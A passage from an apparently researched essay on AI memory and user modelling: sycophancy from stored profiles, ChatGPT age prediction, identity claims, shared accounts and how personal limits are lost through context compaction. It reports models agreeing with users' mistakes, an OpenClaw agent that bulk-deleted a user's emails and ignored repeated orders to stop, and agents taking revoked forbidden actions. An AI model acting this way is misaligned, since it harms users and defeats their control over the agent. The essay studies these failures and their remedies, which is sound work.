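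The test counts some search failures as sycophancy. When a memory conflicted with evidence from an earlier conversation, Qwen3-8B with the SuperMemory system followed the memory 99% of the time, but nearly always because the system had failed to find the evidence. With three other systems, however, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had found the relevant information. When Xiang and colleagues prompted the model to reconsider by asking "Are you sure?", average scores fell by 10 to 28 points.

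### Does a profile make an assistant more agreeable?

Both benchmarks use invented people, but Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. They then summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

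With the profile, such replies increased by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The full conversations had a much smaller effect on the first three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents.

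Conversation history alone, however, did not bring political explanations closer to the student's views. They moved closer only where the model could correctly infer those views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Better inference about a user can therefore make this problem worse.

A larger study from Meta found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. They labelled each claim by whether agreement would be justified, because a profile might lead a model to agree more often with people who are right. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for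 GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else changed little, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the effect fell to 3.9 points.

The memory system can do more damage than the presence of a profile alone. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user argued for a mistaken view and an assistant responded. They then asked a model a related question and counted how often it answered correctly without any history but adopted the user's mistake with it. On moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the old conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes the memory system Mem0 had made from it. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

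The difference arises because the notes keep what the user said and drop the assistant's reply. In a related test, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it dropped to 6.9% if the user then admitted the mistake. So the system can record a correction, provided it comes from the user. This result is awkward for the policy of storing only what users say about themselves, because a note such as "She believes lying to her landlord is fine" may accurately record what the user said and still distort later advice about her tenancy.

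### Keeping the memory without the agreement

The crudest remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues passed the model only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tested a general warning to use memory with caution. The warning helped at least some systems when memories conflicted with evidence, but it lowered scores by 13 to 21 points when the user wanted a personal answer.

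Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemAdapter* that filtering memories will always fall short, because even a true and relevant memory can mislead. They selected test cases in which every memory was accurate and relevant, and adding the memories still cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Whenever a correct answer became wrong, the new answer was the one the memory suggested. In their example, the user is a cardiologist. The assistant should use that fact to decide how technically to explain a new guideline, but not to decide which treatment is right for a patient whose test results point elsewhere.

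Their system therefore works out what each memory may be used for. It lists several tasks in which the memory might come up and what the memory could and couldn't justify in each. It then sets the memory's role in the present task, for example "may affect wording, not the choice of treatment", and checks that the answer stays within that role. On *PersistBench*, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, this reduced sycophancy failures from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%, so more than half of these hard cases still failed. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised overall accuracy on *MemSyco-Bench* for all five systems, but personal answers got worse by 4 to 9 points with three of them.

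With these role limits, a belief's scope also includes which part of an answer it may affect. A designer could store the limits with the entry instead of working them out for every question.

### Why change alone is no fault

Advisers change what people want, and so do friends who recommend things. Someone who asks for help getting into opera wants her tastes to change. Influence can't be wrong in itself, because then an assistant could never suggest anything.

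Carroll and colleagues accept this. They consider treating any departure from a person's initial preferences as a warning sign, but call this very crude because people change anyway. It is better to compare the person with how she would have developed under random suggestions, but this still flags harmless changes. Random suggestions would rarely turn anyone into an opera lover, so the comparison would flag an assistant that was good at introducing people to opera. They treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

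An investigation would have to establish whether the user asked for the change, as the opera beginner did, and whether the company gained by making her easier to please. A new preference for a shop that pays the assistant's maker deserves more suspicion than a new liking for Verdi. The investigation would also have to establish whether she knew about the alternatives and could have had them by asking.

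A belief in the user model should be judged only by whether it is true. If a year of Italian suggestions has given the user a real love of Italian food, "prefers Italian food" is now true and the assistant should keep it. But the assistant can't learn that from choices it arranged itself. It can find out by sometimes offering a varied list, though this means making a few suggestions she won't want. With the figures used earlier, one Italian choice from a varied list is about as much evidence as five from the narrowed list. The assistant should use variety to test the belief. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, random variety sometimes made interests narrow faster, because it helped the system discover which items were most habit-forming.

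The objection is much weaker for questions of fact and judgement. A user who asks whether a supplement works wants an independent opinion, not help developing her taste. If the assistant answers more favourably because she once said she believed in the supplement, she doesn't get that opinion, and she probably won't know. If she then repeats the belief with more confidence, the assistant may store her remark as new evidence of what she thinks, though its own answer helped to produce it.

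## What should settle who the user is?

An assistant that keeps suggesting Italian restaurants may eventually change what its user likes to eat, but its suggestions won't change her age or whether she is a nurse. However, the assistant usually can't check facts about her identity, and she may have good reason to lie about them or keep quiet.

Who the user is involves four separate questions. Is the person typing now the person the memory is about? Is she what she says she is, such as a doctor or an adult? Does she have a sensitive trait, such as an illness, that she has never disclosed? And how does she describe herself, in matters such as her name, gender and faith? Evidence that helps settle one question can be useless for another. A passport may prove that an account holder is 34, but it doesn't show who is using the account now, and it may show a name she stopped using years ago.

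### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

ChatGPT can override the age a user states. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. By December 2025 it was in the early stages of rolling out age prediction on consumer accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times the user is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* classes this as age inference, which is based on behaviour, rather than age estimation, which can be based on a face.

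If the model classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. These restrictions apply even if the user gave an adult's date of birth when signing up. OpenAI also says it defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of someone's age or has too little information. Predictions can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may get an email saying their account has been moved to the teen version.

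To lift the restrictions, adults have to verify their age with Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Correcting their date of birth in the settings doesn't lift them. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age for that account. A selfie alone can only give an estimated age, so an adult who sends nothing else is replacing OpenAI's estimate with Persona's.

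In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted adults would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. But according to its current help page, the option to verify age varies by account, except for adults whose accounts moved after an updated prediction, who can verify at any time. The restrictions have since grown into a separate version of the product, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on 18 August. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported that the global rollout was still expanding six days later.

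### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI's announcements give no error rates for its age-detection system. The only public figure, which Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* attributes to the Wall Street Journal, is that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. There is no matching figure for adults classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that this had happened to "more than a few" paying subscribers, but we can't tell from complaints how common it is.

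An outside test found errors in the other direction. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies.

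A week may be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. But a new account clearly provides too little information, and OpenAI says it defaults to the teen version in that case. On these accounts, the registered age seems to have decided which version applied. The statement "I'm 13" changed the wording of the replies but not the protections, so the assistant applied the right belief about the user's age only to its wording.

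### What the default costs adults

OpenAI's policy follows from the threshold formula if failing to protect a teenager does much more harm than restricting an adult. If it does nine times as much harm, ChatGPT should apply the restrictions whenever the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 0.1. Many of the people it restricts will then be adults.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to minors, and the system catches 44 of them, or 88%, in line with the Journal's figure. The table shows how the result depends on how often the system mistakes adults for minors, a rate nobody has published.

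| Adults wrongly restricted | Number of adults | Adults as a share of all restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 18% |
| 5% | about 48 | 52% |
| 10% | 95 | 68% |

Even in the last row, the policy does more good than harm if the nine-to-one ratio is right, because protecting 44 teenagers would then justify restricting up to 396 adults, or 42% of them. If missing a teenager is only three times as bad as restricting an adult, the limit falls to 132 adults, or 14%. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so each percentage point could mean millions of people.

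The harm to an adult mistaken for a teenager depends mostly on the appeal. Someone who is happy to take a selfie loses a few minutes once, but someone who has no valid ID, or won't give a company a picture of their face, may have to accept the restrictions or leave. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar understood OpenAI's reasons but asked for "a less invasive way". The errors also won't fall evenly, because a teacher who plans lessons in the afternoon, or a parent who helps with algebra every evening, will look more like a teenager than most adults do.

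The benefit to teenagers depends on how well the restrictions work. ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role play in the institute's tests both before and after the August launch. From accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the testers also sent 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to need a referral for help. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after, while the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not explain these differences.

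Treating a user of uncertain age as a minor is reasonable for restrictions that an adult can lift easily. No one can judge whether OpenAI has set the threshold well without knowing how often adults are misclassified as minors, and only OpenAI can measure that on real accounts.

### When a user claims to be a doctor

An adult who wants to leave the teen version is asking for fewer restrictions, and so is someone who says "I'm a nurse" before asking for the maximum dose of a sedative. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, allows Claude to say more about doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pose as professionals to get around its safeguards. Anthropic also wants Claude to scrutinize requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

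One reason for this difference is that wrongly granting latitude can do serious harm, while needless caution usually does little. Another is that a claim that unlocks something is weaker evidence, because people who don't qualify have a reason to make it. Suppose one in ten people who ask about the sedative is a nurse, half of the nurses say so, and 5% of the others falsely claim to be nurses. The claim multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 10% to 53%. Once word gets around that the claim works, 25% of the others may make it. The claim then only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 18%. Few adults have anything to gain by pretending to be 13, so that claim keeps its value as evidence.

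Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group. If a user who claims to be a nurse asks for a medicine's dose and that dose is printed on the packet, the assistant can answer whether or not the claim is true. If even a few of the people sending a message could use the answer to do great harm, a claim that anyone can type shouldn't be enough to get it.

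Memory adds a risk that a single conversation doesn't have. If the assistant saves "user is a nurse" without noting that this is only the user's claim, it may treat a statement that was 53% likely in March as a fact in June. The user's word is enough for using medical terms without explaining them, since a mistake there would only lead to a follow-up question, but not for giving answers that Claude would refuse to give a stranger.

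Anthropic and OpenAI resolve doubts about age in opposite directions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults unless there are signs that they aren't, and to avoid making assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's default is to treat users as under 18 when their age is in doubt. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) combines this default with principles for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI has added to its Model Spec, the written rules for its models. The companies differ partly because Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, while OpenAI admits people from the age of 13.

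Even a claim that calls for caution can cause trouble if the assistant applies it too widely. If a nephew borrows his aunt's phone and types "I'm 13", the assistant should protect him immediately, but only for that conversation. Moving her whole account to the teen version should require more evidence, such as several weeks of similar conversations with no sign of an adult.

### Traits the user has never mentioned

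Models also form beliefs about users who have said nothing about who they are. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote artificial conversations containing cues that people stereotypically associate with particular groups. By questioning the models about the user and examining their internal activity, they found that the models inferred demographic traits from the cues. For a number of groups, the inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group.

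This is a problem for any policy that relies on correcting the user model. A user could correct the entry about her background and still get answers that rest on the stereotype, because the model draws the same conclusion again from the way she writes. Neplenbroek and colleagues reduced the effect by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. That requires access to the model's internals, which many companies that build assistants on other firms' models don't have.

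Among sensitive traits, health has the most evidence from real accounts. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 7,051 saved memories from 766 of them. A language model labelled 41% of the memories as health-related. ChatGPT had saved about 95% of the memories without a detected request from the user, much as Dash and colleagues found in Europe.

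The 41% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Of the memories labelled health-related, 62% recorded details such as age, gender or occupation, which the researchers included because people often give them as background to a medical question. The same model rated 82% of all the memories as posing no health-privacy risk, and 3.6% as posing a high or extreme risk.

A smaller group of entries is more worrying, with 135 about stigmatised conditions, a category that covers mental health, reproductive health and drug use, and 125 about symptoms. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, ChatGPT had recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. Without a date, an entry like this makes a week's illness look like a chronic condition.

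Zaman and Hoque's examples show that ChatGPT can turn passing symptoms into lasting traits, but their counts don't support their conclusion that it did so selectively. Symptoms made up 16% of the health-related conversations and only 4% of the health-related memories. The share with a high or extreme risk was the same in both. The data also predate ChatGPT's rewritten profiles, so they don't show what the current system keeps.

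An assistant can often meet a need without naming the trait behind it. If a user asks for halal recipes, the assistant can record "wants halal recipes", which is what she said and all it needs to plan dinner. Recording "is Muslim" would add a guess about her faith that would be wrong if she were cooking for her in-laws, and could be dangerous if the wrong person read it. On the theory of moral encroachment, the guess might wrong her even if no such person ever read it.

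### When several people use one account

The labels in Zaman and Hoque's study are also weak because the instructions told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A mother who typed "what helps a fever of 39?" while holding a sick toddler would count as having disclosed her own fever. An assistant that makes the same assumption would save the fever to its model of her.

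Shared accounts limit how much even an honest statement can prove. Suppose one message in ten on a family's account comes from someone other than the account holder. If the assistant reads "I'm allergic to penicillin" and has no other clue to who wrote it, there is roughly a 10% chance that the allergy is somebody else's, so no single message on that account could meet a threshold of 0.95 for a belief about the account holder. The assistant can still mention the allergy when anyone on the account asks about antibiotics, without knowing whose it is.

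Permissions can't be shared as safely. Once Persona has confirmed that a mother is an adult, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age on her account. If her 12-year-old son then borrows it, he gets the adult version without the age prediction that might have detected him. The check only established who owned the account on the day it was done. To protect him, ChatGPT would have to keep responding to signs of a child in the conversation, whatever it knew about the owner.

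If a mother and her son share an account, and she asks about mortgages while he asks about fractions, a profile built from both describes neither of them. More data won't help until the system allows for the possibility of two users. Abrupt changes in spelling, subject and time of day are evidence that there may be two, and the assistant can keep such conversations out of the user model until it can identify who wrote them. Separate profiles for each family member would be more reliable, provided people remembered to switch between them.

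Purchases for other people cause the same confusion even when only one person uses the account. A man who orders large-print crosswords and hearing-aid batteries for his father will soon seem elderly himself. The assistant should record what he bought and leave the recipient blank until it knows. It can usually find out by asking "Is this for you?", which is much less intrusive than asking about his eyesight.

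### Names, gender and faith

The assistant should accept a user's own word about how she describes herself, without asking for proof. If she says her name is Sam, it should call her Sam, even if her email account shows a different name. The EU's highest court held in Deldits, a case about correcting a person's recorded gender, that even public authorities are limited in the proof they can demand.

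If a user asks to be called Sam, the assistant should call her Sam, but her preference doesn't determine which name an airline will accept. If her passport still has the name Samantha, the assistant needs to store both names and use Samantha only for bookings and official forms. The two entries are consistent because one records what to call her and the other records the name on her passport.

A changed name is also an exception to the usual advice on updates, which is to keep the old value as history. Keeping a record of a former job does little harm, but a former name that turns up in a draft email can expose someone who has changed gender or is hiding from a violent partner. The user should decide whether the assistant keeps a former name.

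### What inference may decide

An assistant should almost never settle a belief about who its user is by inference alone. The user is a better source on how she describes herself than any pattern in her behaviour. If she hasn't disclosed a trait, her silence may be deliberate, and the assistant can usually respond to the need without concluding anything about the trait. Fluent medical language is some evidence that she is a nurse, but people can imitate it or have a model write it for them.

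Inference can still justify temporary caution without the assistant deciding who the user is. For example, the assistant can warn that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, or avoid violent material for the rest of the conversation if the typing suddenly looks like a child's.

Age prediction goes further, because its conclusion lasts and can override what the user has said. The best defence of it is that a 14-year-old who wants the adult version will say she is 19, so a system that always believed users would protect only the teenagers who told the truth. Even so, as with a possible nut allergy, the system should record the precaution ("treated as under 18") and not the guess ("is under 18"). It should use the guess only to protect the user, and give adults a way to remove the precaution without a photograph of their face or an identity document.

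## What should it take to relax a hard limit?

A user who tells her assistant never to offer her alcohol has chosen that hard limit herself, unlike an adult who wants to remove a restriction ChatGPT applied because it mistook her for a teenager. If the user later asks which wine goes with lamb, the assistant has to decide whether her request changes her earlier instruction. It would be a mistake to let the request override the instruction just because it is newer.

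A preference is a prediction of what the user will want, so a contrary request suggests that the prediction was wrong. A limit governs what the assistant does regardless of what the user wants at the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, say that such an instruction applies until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. In their example, a user asks the assistant to email Sarah and, from now on, to show the user every draft before sending it. That condition still applies after the email to Sarah is sent.

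People also set limits because they expect to want the forbidden thing, so a request for it is weak evidence that they have changed their minds. Suppose that before a user asks about wine, the assistant puts the chance that she has changed her mind about alcohol at 5%. If she set the limit only because she disliked the taste, she would rarely ask about wine, and the request might be twenty times as likely after a change of mind as before one. The probability would then rise to 51%. If she is recovering from an addiction, she might well ask in a weak moment while still wanting the limit to hold, and she may have set it for that very situation. The request might then be only twice as likely after a change of mind, and the probability would rise to just under 10%.

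### One request for wine, read four ways

A user might write "never offer me alcohol" in March, without giving a reason, and ask in June, "What wine goes with roast lamb?" Read literally, the two don't conflict, because answering a question isn't offering. She may have meant only that. But if she wrote the instruction after a winter of heavy drinking, she might have wanted the assistant to avoid the subject altogether, and it can't tell which she meant from those four words.

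| Reading | What is going on | What should happen to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | She wants a glass on her anniversary | It stays |
| Gift | The wine is for her guests | It stays, and may never have covered this |
| Relapse | She had stopped drinking and is about to start again | It stays, and matters more than ever |
| Change of mind | She no longer wants the limit | It ends once she says so |

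The limit survives on three of the four readings, so the assistant shouldn't delete it on this evidence, however it replies. The reply is the harder part. A short question would help, such as "You asked me in March not to suggest alcohol. Is this for you or for guests?" If the wine is for guests, the assistant can suggest one. If she is relapsing, the question puts her earlier decision in front of her before she acts, which is about as much as an assistant can reasonably do. It doesn't need to know why she set the limit, and asking whether she has a drinking problem would be intrusive. (A voice assistant should be more careful still, because her guests may be in the room.)

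If she answers "for me, just tonight", she may be making an exception or relapsing. Refusing to name a wine would achieve little, because she could easily find one online, and it would treat her as unable to decide for herself. Ordering a case of it for delivery is different, because then the assistant is supplying the alcohol. Unless she has arranged something stricter in advance, the assistant should answer the question, keep the limit in place, and, starting tomorrow, go back to not mentioning alcohol.

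### Limits that vanish without a decision

In the cases so far, the assistant at least remembers the limit. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the system replaces a long working history with a summary so that the model can continue. The instruction disappeared in the process, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, then ran to the computer to stop it there. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Goldman, 2026). Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her orders to stop.

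Wang and colleagues recreated the first part of this with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. They gave it an inbox, told it not to act until instructed, and compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message telling the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards.

The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so even a user who suspects that the agent has forgotten can't rely on a reminder.

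The same researchers built a larger test, ConPACT, released in August 2026. They inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and online research, then compacted the histories. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Emphatic wording helped a little. In the tool-use histories, one summariser kept 9% of constraints stated in passing and 22% of those that began "This is an important constraint". Constraints stated shortly before compaction also survived more often, but a standing limit usually comes early in the conversation.

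Other studies suggest that compaction damages prohibitions more than other instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) took 269 instructions that people gave a coding agent in 44 real sessions and traced them through the next compaction.

| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

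The summaries kept 81% of the instructions overall, far more than in ConPACT. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ConPACT mostly used smaller open models and planted a constraint unrelated to the rest of the conversation, whereas these users gave instructions about the work they were doing. But even in this more favourable setting, the summaries lost more than a third of the "don't touch this" instructions.

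Salle and colleagues think models drop prohibitions from summaries because they keep what they need to continue the task, and they can continue without a prohibition. An agent that forgets what it was building can look at its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The losses compound because each new summary starts from the last one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped an average of 0.9 of them and the tenth dropped 1.9, although the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5.

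*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports a similar decline for safety rules taken from real agents' configuration files. Using Claude Code's compaction prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

They also found that GPT-5.4 mini often missed safety rules phrased as statements of fact, which is how user models tend to store limits. They wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked the model to identify them as rules. It recognised every command, but only 62% of the statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When they asked instead whether some action would become unsafe if the sentence were missing, it caught 90% of the statements. A memory system that rewrites "never give me anything with nuts" as "user is allergic to nuts" may therefore make the limit easier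 to lose.

Whether an assistant keeps to a limit also depends on where the limit is stored. In Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026), seven models never broke a rule they could see, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. In a smaller comparison, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. It made no difference when the rule was in the system message, the standing text that software usually protects from compaction. Companies tend to put their own rules there, so compaction may remove a user's limits while leaving the company's rules in place.

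Chen also found that compaction did far more damage to rules a model would have no other reason to follow, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, than to rules against things models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Most personal limits are of the first kind, because they rule out things that would ordinarily be helpful, such as suggesting a wine, and are wrong only because the user said not to do them.

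A model can also stop following a prohibition that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules early in a debugging session and added descriptions of 20 extra tools to the conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth. It still included a required incident number in every reply, so checking for the number would not have revealed the problem. Compliance hardly fell in one of the four models with detailed results, and nobody has shown that compliance with more serious limits falls at the same rate as compliance with rules about bullet points.

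### Keeping the limit where a summary can't reach it

The most promising remedy is to store limits separately from the conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived, copy any constraint into a list, and attach the list to the summary after compaction. This kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints. When the assistant then had to choose between two actions, one of which broke the constraint, it chose correctly about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary, which is close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Zerhoudi and colleagues got a similar result by sorting the contents of memory by type and copying safety rules word for word, which preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds.

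Software can enforce some limits on an assistant's actions even if the model forgets them. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that a boundary such as "don't push until I review" can be lost when the conversation is compacted, and recommends a permission rule for a lasting guarantee. The program enforces permission rules, whereas Anthropic describes Claude's memories as context, not enforced configuration. A permission rule can enforce "ask before deleting" by blocking the delete command, but it can't enforce "never offer me alcohol", which the assistant could break in ordinary text, such as a dinner suggestion. For limits of that kind, the best available protection is probably to store the limit and run a second check on the reply.

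An assistant can store a limit safely and still follow an older permission. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with a policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it. Two of the systems, one of them with a default filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the old permission first every time. Agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When entries marked as revoked were filtered out, the agents never took the forbidden action.

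The filter works only if the old policy has been marked as revoked, and the systems often failed to mark it. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in ordinary prose, three systems recorded the old policy as revoked in none of nine scenarios, and the other two did so in four and six. Suppose a user once told her assistant to add a bottle of red wine to every grocery order and has since stopped drinking. The assistant may store her new limit alongside the old permission and retrieve the permission first whenever she shops.

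### What should count as taking a limit back

A user can take back a limit in plain words, and the assistant first has to recognise when they have done so. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember the way people want to work with them, makes a useful distinction in its prompts. "Go ahead" or "yes, book it" gives the assistant permission to act, but praise, a complaint, a question, or a request to change the reply does not.

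Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a separate check reviews the agent's actions, applies a stricter test to what Anthropic calls soft blocks. A user can lift a soft block only with a message that directly describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A user's request can't lift a hard block.

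Under the soft rule, the assistant could suggest a wine if the user said "suggest a wine for Saturday", but not if the user only said "plan Saturday's dinner". The limit would still apply to later requests. This is a good model for personal limits because it separates making an exception from ending the limit. To end the limit, the user should have to mention it, for example by saying "you can suggest alcohol again".

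The revocation must also come from the user herself. Someone else's email saying "she's fine with wine now" doesn't count. Zhan and colleagues found that memory systems often store other people's claims as the user's own, so the assistant should check the original message and not its own note about it. Similarly, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, recommends keeping standing permissions where the model can't write, so that it can't grant itself more. The guide also describes permissions ranging from one exact command to everything a tool can do. Narrow permissions mean more requests for approval, but they keep "yes, delete those ten" from becoming permission to delete anything else.

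Asking the user to confirm takes a few seconds and catches misunderstandings. The question works best if it quotes the limit with its date and offers a choice between "just this once" and "from now on". A yes is weaker evidence than it seems, because people approve things without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that its automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That result is about programmers approving commands. People may take more care over a rule they set for themselves, but even a careful answer can come from the same impulse as the request to relax the limit.

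Waiting is a better way to test whether a request is an impulse. The table shows why, using invented figures for how likely the recovering user is to repeat her request after different waits. It starts with the 10% chance that she has really changed her mind and treats every other request as a craving.

| She repeats the request | If she has changed her mind | If it was a craving | Chance that the change is real |
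|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds later | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| The next day | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A week later | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Asking "are you sure?" immediately adds almost no evidence, because a person with a craving will also say yes. Asking again after a week adds a good deal. These numbers measure only how settled her wish is, so they don't justify the assistant imposing a wait she never agreed to.

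A user can agree to a hard limit in advance, which philosophers and economists call precommitment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. An agreement of this kind is called a "Ulysses contract". In psychiatry, the term covers instructions that a patient gives while well about treatment they expect to refuse when ill. Gambling self-exclusion applies the same idea. The gambler asks to be barred for a set term, and in many schemes can't end the bar early just by asking.

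A user could name a friend or sponsor who has to agree before the assistant lifts a limit, which protects her when she distrusts her own judgement. But this also reveals the limit to that person and gives them power over her, which a controlling partner could abuse. An assistant should therefore involve a second person only if the user chose that person herself, and should let her set up the arrangement in private.

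What it should take to relax a limit depends on what the limit protects against. "Ask before deleting" protects the user from the assistant's mistakes, so her clear instruction should be enough to lift it immediately. She shouldn't have to wait a week to empty a full disk. An allergy is a fact about her body, so the assistant should need strong evidence before dropping that limit, as the 0.99 threshold for nuts showed. An allergist's test result provides such evidence, but waiting doesn't. A delay makes sense only for a limit she set against her own future wishes. If a limit protects her guests, she shouldn't be able to lift it alone.

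### Holding someone to an old decision

Strict rules for revoking a limit can hold people to decisions they have outgrown. If a user writes "never offer me alcohol" in March and asks for wine in June, it isn't obvious that the earlier instruction should prevail. She may have written it in a panic, or to please a partner she has since left. An assistant that follows it anyway is overruling her about her own life, and may be doing so because it misread what she wrote.

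The assistant should keep each limit as narrow as the user made it. Many limits apply only for a limited time, such as during a pregnancy, a course of antibiotics or a month of fasting, and the assistant should store when the limit ends along with the limit itself. It should also store any exception. One prompt in *Why Bother Me Again?* instructs the model to read a ban to the end and look for phrases such as "except" or "apart from", because "no alcohol except at weddings" allows alcohol at weddings. If the assistant later shortens this to "no alcohol", it has made the limit stricter than the user did.

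Expiry dates help with limits that have no natural end, but letting a limit lapse silently can be dangerous. A user who set a one-year limit on alcohol may be most vulnerable when the year is up, and an allergy doesn't lapse. It is safer for the assistant to ask whether the limit still applies once the date arrives, and to keep the limit in force until the user answers. The assistant should ask at a neutral moment, not while she is choosing a restaurant.

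The strongest answer is to let the user decide in advance what it should take to relax a limit. When she sets one, the assistant can ask whether she wants to be able to drop it at any time or have it hold for a while even if she asks to drop it. If she chooses a thirty-day wait, an assistant that makes her wait is following her instructions. If she never chose a wait, the assistant should relax the limit as soon as she clearly asks and confirms once. Changes that make a limit stricter should always take effect at once.

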